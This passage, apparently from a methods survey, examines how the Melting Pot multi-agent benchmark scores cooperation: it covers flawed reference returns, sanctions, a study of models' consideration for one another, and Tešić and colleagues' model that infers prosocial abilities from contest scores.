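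The reference return can also include gains from exploitation. Suppose four of the five bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperate and one always defects, and cooperators fill the three focal places in the reference case. The defector then exploits seven players and gets 35, while each cooperating bot gets 18. If the focal players instead cooperate with everyone except the defector, the defector's return falls to 4 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 23. The cooperating bots still get 18, so the bots' mean return falls from 21.4 to 19. The focal players therefore fail because they stopped one bot from exploiting them.

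A reference return can also be too low. In the earlier Clean Up example, the bot that does all the cleaning gets no apples. Seven such bots might also get nothing, because each waits for another to start. By this standard, the focal players did no harm, and killing an idle bot in Territory doesn't count as harm either.

Justified sanctions can also lower the background return. Suppose a bot in Harvest strips the trees and gets 60 apples, while four other bots and three focal players get 40 each. A focal player gives up 1 point to fine it 50 points, and the bot then harvests less and ends with 45 apples. The trees recover, and everyone else gets 50 apples. The group's total rises by 4 points even after both deductions, and seven of the eight players are better off. But the bots' mean return falls from 44 to 39 because one of them was fined.

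Melting Pot's designers know how they built each bot, so they could fix some of these failures by applying the condition only to bots that never defect, attack or overharvest first. In the example with one defector, the four cooperators keep their 18 points and the focal players pass. In Harvest, the fine no longer counts against the player who imposed it, and the other four bots gain. Knowing the bots' types doesn't help when apples are scarce or reference returns are low. In those cases, the tester also needs a record of what the focal players did, such as who fired first and who cleaned.

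*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses behaviour of this kind to measure how much consideration language models show one another. It tested five models in seven settings, recording, for example, whether a model supported a distressed assistant working under it and whether it gave the models in its experiments a way to leave. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most consideration overall. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards models from their own family than towards others, so a test that pairs a model only with models from its own family could overestimate how considerate it is towards others. Considerate behaviour doesn't prove that the other player ended up better off, so testers would still need to measure returns.

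### Inferring prosocial abilities from contest scores

Tešić and colleagues tried to infer from the focal scores in the 2023 contest which cooperative abilities each entry had, rather than measuring what happened to the bots.

The contest organisers had labelled each of the 51 final scenarios yes or no for 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues dropped three labels that applied to exactly the same scenarios as others. They also dropped six that weren't associated with lower scores, since they expected a real demand to make a scenario harder. This left seven: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, time pressure, being a visitor and dealing with prosocial newcomers.

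They divided each entry's 80 episodes per scenario into blocks of five and averaged the scores within each block. This gave 16 results per scenario and 816 per entry, or 204 for the weaker entries that played only 20 episodes per scenario. They used 80% of these results to fit a separate model for each entry and kept the rest to test its predictions.

The model gives an entry an ability $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1 for each demand $j$, and a single "base chance" $\rho$ for demands that are absent. For a given scenario, it multiplies seven numbers:

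$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario has demand } j, \\ \rho & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

The result, $\Lambda$, is the entry's expected score on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the model multiplies the abilities, a strong ability can't fully make up for a weak one. The fitting procedure finds which values of $\theta_j$ and $\rho$ are plausible given the observed scores.

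The table shows the average estimates for the contest's highest-scoring entry and for an entry from another team. The last two rows apply the formula to them.

| | Highest-scoring entry | Entry from another team |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor ability | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Convention-following ability | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Reciprocity ability | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Expected score with no demands | 0.30 | 0.23 |
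| Expected score with only the reciprocity demand | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The winner is ahead when a scenario has no demands but falls behind when one requires reciprocity. This fits its hand-written rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which make it defect most of the time regardless of its partner. Small differences in base chance matter more than they seem to, because the model multiplies it by itself up to seven times.

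Tešić and colleagues found that high-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. They conclude that the leading teams plausibly exploited a weakness in the contest by gaining much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability. They add that general competence could explain the result.

The base-chance finding is weaker evidence than it seems. Most labels apply to few scenarios, so $\rho$ makes up many of the numbers the model multiplies. An entry that scores well overall, for whatever reason, will therefore tend to have a high base chance. The differences in reciprocity and convention-following are more informative, because a generally better entry should have done better on those too.

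The model's estimates are probably less certain than they look, because it treats the 16 results from one scenario as separate pieces of evidence even though they all have the same labels and the same kinds of bots. The model also leaves out which game a scenario belongs to, as Tešić and colleagues acknowledge, so a low score for an ability may partly reflect a game that the team played badly. An earlier model in *Melting Pot Contest* included the four games but had only four labels for demands.

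For most entries, the model predicted new results better than the entry's average score did, but it predicted poorly for several. Tešić and colleagues interpret only the entries for which it explained more than a quarter of the variation. These tests may still overstate how well the model would predict unfamiliar scenarios. If they split the results at random, nearly every scenario would have supplied results for both fitting and testing.

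The model uses only focal scores, which is its most serious limit for measuring cooperation. Suppose the organisers label a Prisoner's Dilemma scenario with cooperating bots as requiring reciprocity. An entry that cooperates with everyone gets 21, and one that cooperates only with its own kind gets 31. The model would give the second entry a higher estimate of ability to reciprocate, although it defects against bots that have always cooperated. The contest organisers also recorded the bots' returns, so researchers could fit the same kind of model to the harm to the bots in each scenario and see which demands are associated with greater harm.
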